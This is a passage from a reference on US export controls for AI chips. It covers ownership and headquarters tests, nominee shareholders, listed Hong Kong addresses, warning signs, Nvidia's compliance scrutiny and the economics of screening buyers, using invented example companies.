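Ownership research has become more important as a result. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the affected countries. Ms East, Dune's founder, should therefore come up in the research even though the licence requirement depends on Dune's headquarters. The seller must also look into the data centre's customers, who are not named in its company file.

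The rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does not apply to buyers that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent, provided reporting requirements are met. This exemption gives a front company in Malaysia a reason to come under the ownership of a US parent.

### How a nominee defeats both tests

Suppose Mr Crane, the invented nominee, holds Maple's 25% of Nettle in his own name. The register then shows Ivy with 30%, Crane with 25% and the founder with 45%. A seller who adds up the stakes held by listed parties gets 30% instead of the true 55%, and so finds no automatic restriction.

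The headquarters test fails in much the same way, because Alder's records trace ownership only as far as Birch and Crane and so don't show Dune's headquarters in China. If Crane instead held an American company on Dune's behalf, hiding Dune in the same way might make a Malaysian buyer look exempt from the new licence requirement.

Dune would still be Alder's real parent, and a seller who learned of Crane's agreement could not rely on the register. But the nominee hides Dune from the seller's search, so the law has an effect only if someone discovers the agreement. Lowering the ownership threshold from 50% to 25% would not help, because the register shows Dune with no stake.

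Minority stakes are still worth investigating. The seller can see that a listed company owns 30% of Nettle, which is reason enough to ask how Crane paid for his shares and who instructs him. The seller has no such lead when a front has no visible link to a listed company.

### Listed addresses in Hong Kong

In June 2024, BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because it was concerned that shell companies were diverting goods to Russia. BIS mentioned company-secretarial and logistics firms whose addresses it associates with large volumes of diversion. Because a service provider can quickly replace one shell company with another, an address entry covers any new company that operates from the same place, whatever its name and whoever owns it.

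Such an address may also have honest users. Suppose BIS lists an office in Harvest Centre, an invented building, and Sorrel, a genuine engineering firm, uses it because its company secretary is there. A seller with an order from Sorrel should work through these steps:

1. Compare the full address, including floor and unit, with the entry. Another tenant of the tower may not be affected.
2. Check the address of every party to the deal. The requirement covers purchasers, intermediate and ultimate consignees and end users, so a freight forwarder at the address can trigger it.
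3. Read the entry to see which goods need a licence.
4. If the requirement applies, obtain a licence before shipping. Evidence that Sorrel is honest belongs in the application and does not replace it.

The wording covers a party "operating at" the address, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a firm that only receives official mail there. A cautious seller would treat such a firm as covered or ask BIS. The regulations provide for removal requests from the address's owner or operator, and the entry does not name Sorrel, so Sorrel's quickest remedy may be to move. The seller should then confirm that Sorrel has moved its business and has not just bought another mailing address.

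An address entry does not extend to the subsidiaries of companies that use the address. If Sorrel has a subsidiary elsewhere, the Affiliates Rule would not restrict it merely because Sorrel uses a listed address. BIS accepts that a company at a different location may not present the same risk.

### What a warning sign requires

BIS's May 2025 guidance on chip diversion includes the checks on formation dates, telephone numbers and virtual offices described at the start of this reference. A seller who finds a warning sign must look for an explanation and hold the shipment until it has one, but the sign alone does not prohibit the sale. A seller who deliberately avoids asking cannot rely on its ignorance, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen.

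Later BIS rules added to these checks. The September 2025 rule treats shared directors and minority stakes as warning signs. Kharon argues that these signs remain central while the rule is suspended. It has a commercial interest in that view, but BIS's earlier guidance supports it. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires the company receiving the chips to screen remote users. The licence applicant must also list any remote users who are in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

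The seller should be able to check Alder's explanation. If Alder says its new telephone number belongs to its accountant, the seller can look up the accountant's number independently and call it. If Alder says it has no Chinese parent, a signed statement adds little to what the register shows. Its shareholder list, the source of its deposit and a contract with a data centre would be more informative, because if the claim were false, Alder would have to make several documents from different parties agree.

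### Nvidia's checks under scrutiny

Sellers rarely publish how they check customers, so most public knowledge of Nvidia's methods comes from investigations and hearings. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company about its compliance practices (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations*, 2026). In October, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's investigation of customers. In November, the Treasury Secretary questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold to shell companies and called for anyone responsible to be held accountable, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*.

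Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged in answers to senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He again denied that Nvidia had knowingly supplied diverters, and said it had created new compliance posts and a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help identify where its chips are.

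Location data could show that a server had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, which company records can't, but it would not show that a nominee owned the Malaysian company or that a Chinese customer was using the server remotely.

Huang also explained why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. He said Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes" during data-centre inspections. The US request a month earlier for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed may also have influenced the decision. Huang's account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement in December 2025 that its inspections had accounted for all the chips, unless inspectors saw the boxes later. Huang told Warren that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips and that Nvidia's earlier denials were not lies.

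The Justice Department has taken a milder view than the Treasury Secretary. On 6 December, Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, said the department had no evidence that Nvidia was violating the law, according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). But Nvidia could have obeyed the law and still had checks that a determined front could pass.

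People also disagree about how much the law required Nvidia to know. Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that it had to know its buyers. The headquarters requirement supports this argument for the period after November 2023, since a seller cannot apply it without asking who a buyer's parent is. But the broader duty to determine the ownership of every foreign party came with the Affiliates Rule, months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's position in the supply chain also matters, because it sells many chips to server makers, which may know the next buyer much better than Nvidia does.

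### Refusing an honest customer or supplying a front

In the earlier example of 1,000 new firms, a seller that refused every address match would turn away roughly five honest customers for each front it stopped. The honest firms might lose a contract or buy from one of the seller's foreign competitors. If every seller used the same aggregator, one mistaken link could shut a firm out of the market.

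A missed front is rarer but can be far more expensive. Suppose Alder's order is worth $50 million and would earn the seller $5 million. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $100 million here. If the authorities caught one such sale in five and imposed the maximum, supplying a front would cost the seller $20 million on average. With a 17% chance that Alder is a front, as in the address search, the seller's choices look like this:

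| Choice | Average result for the seller |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Zero |
| Sell without further checks | $1.6 million gain |
| Spend $100,000 on checks that expose 80% of fronts and clear every honest firm | $3.5 million gain |

Checking is the best choice even for a seller that cares only about money. When checks are unavailable, however, such a seller would expect to profit from a sale whenever the chance that the buyer is a front was below 25%. If each missed front did $200 million of harm to everyone else, the sale would be worthwhile for society only when that chance was below 2.5%. This difference is a good reason for the law to require sellers to resolve warning signs before selling.

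Stronger enforcement brings the two figures closer together. In November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. If the authorities caught two in five bad sales instead of one in five, the seller's break-even point would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and selling to Alder without further checks would lose money on average.

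Few sellers would spend $100,000 investigating a $50,000 purchase, so a front could avoid detailed checks by dividing a large order among several companies. A seller that reserves detailed checks for large orders should therefore combine orders from customers that share a director, phone number or delivery address before deciding which orders are small.
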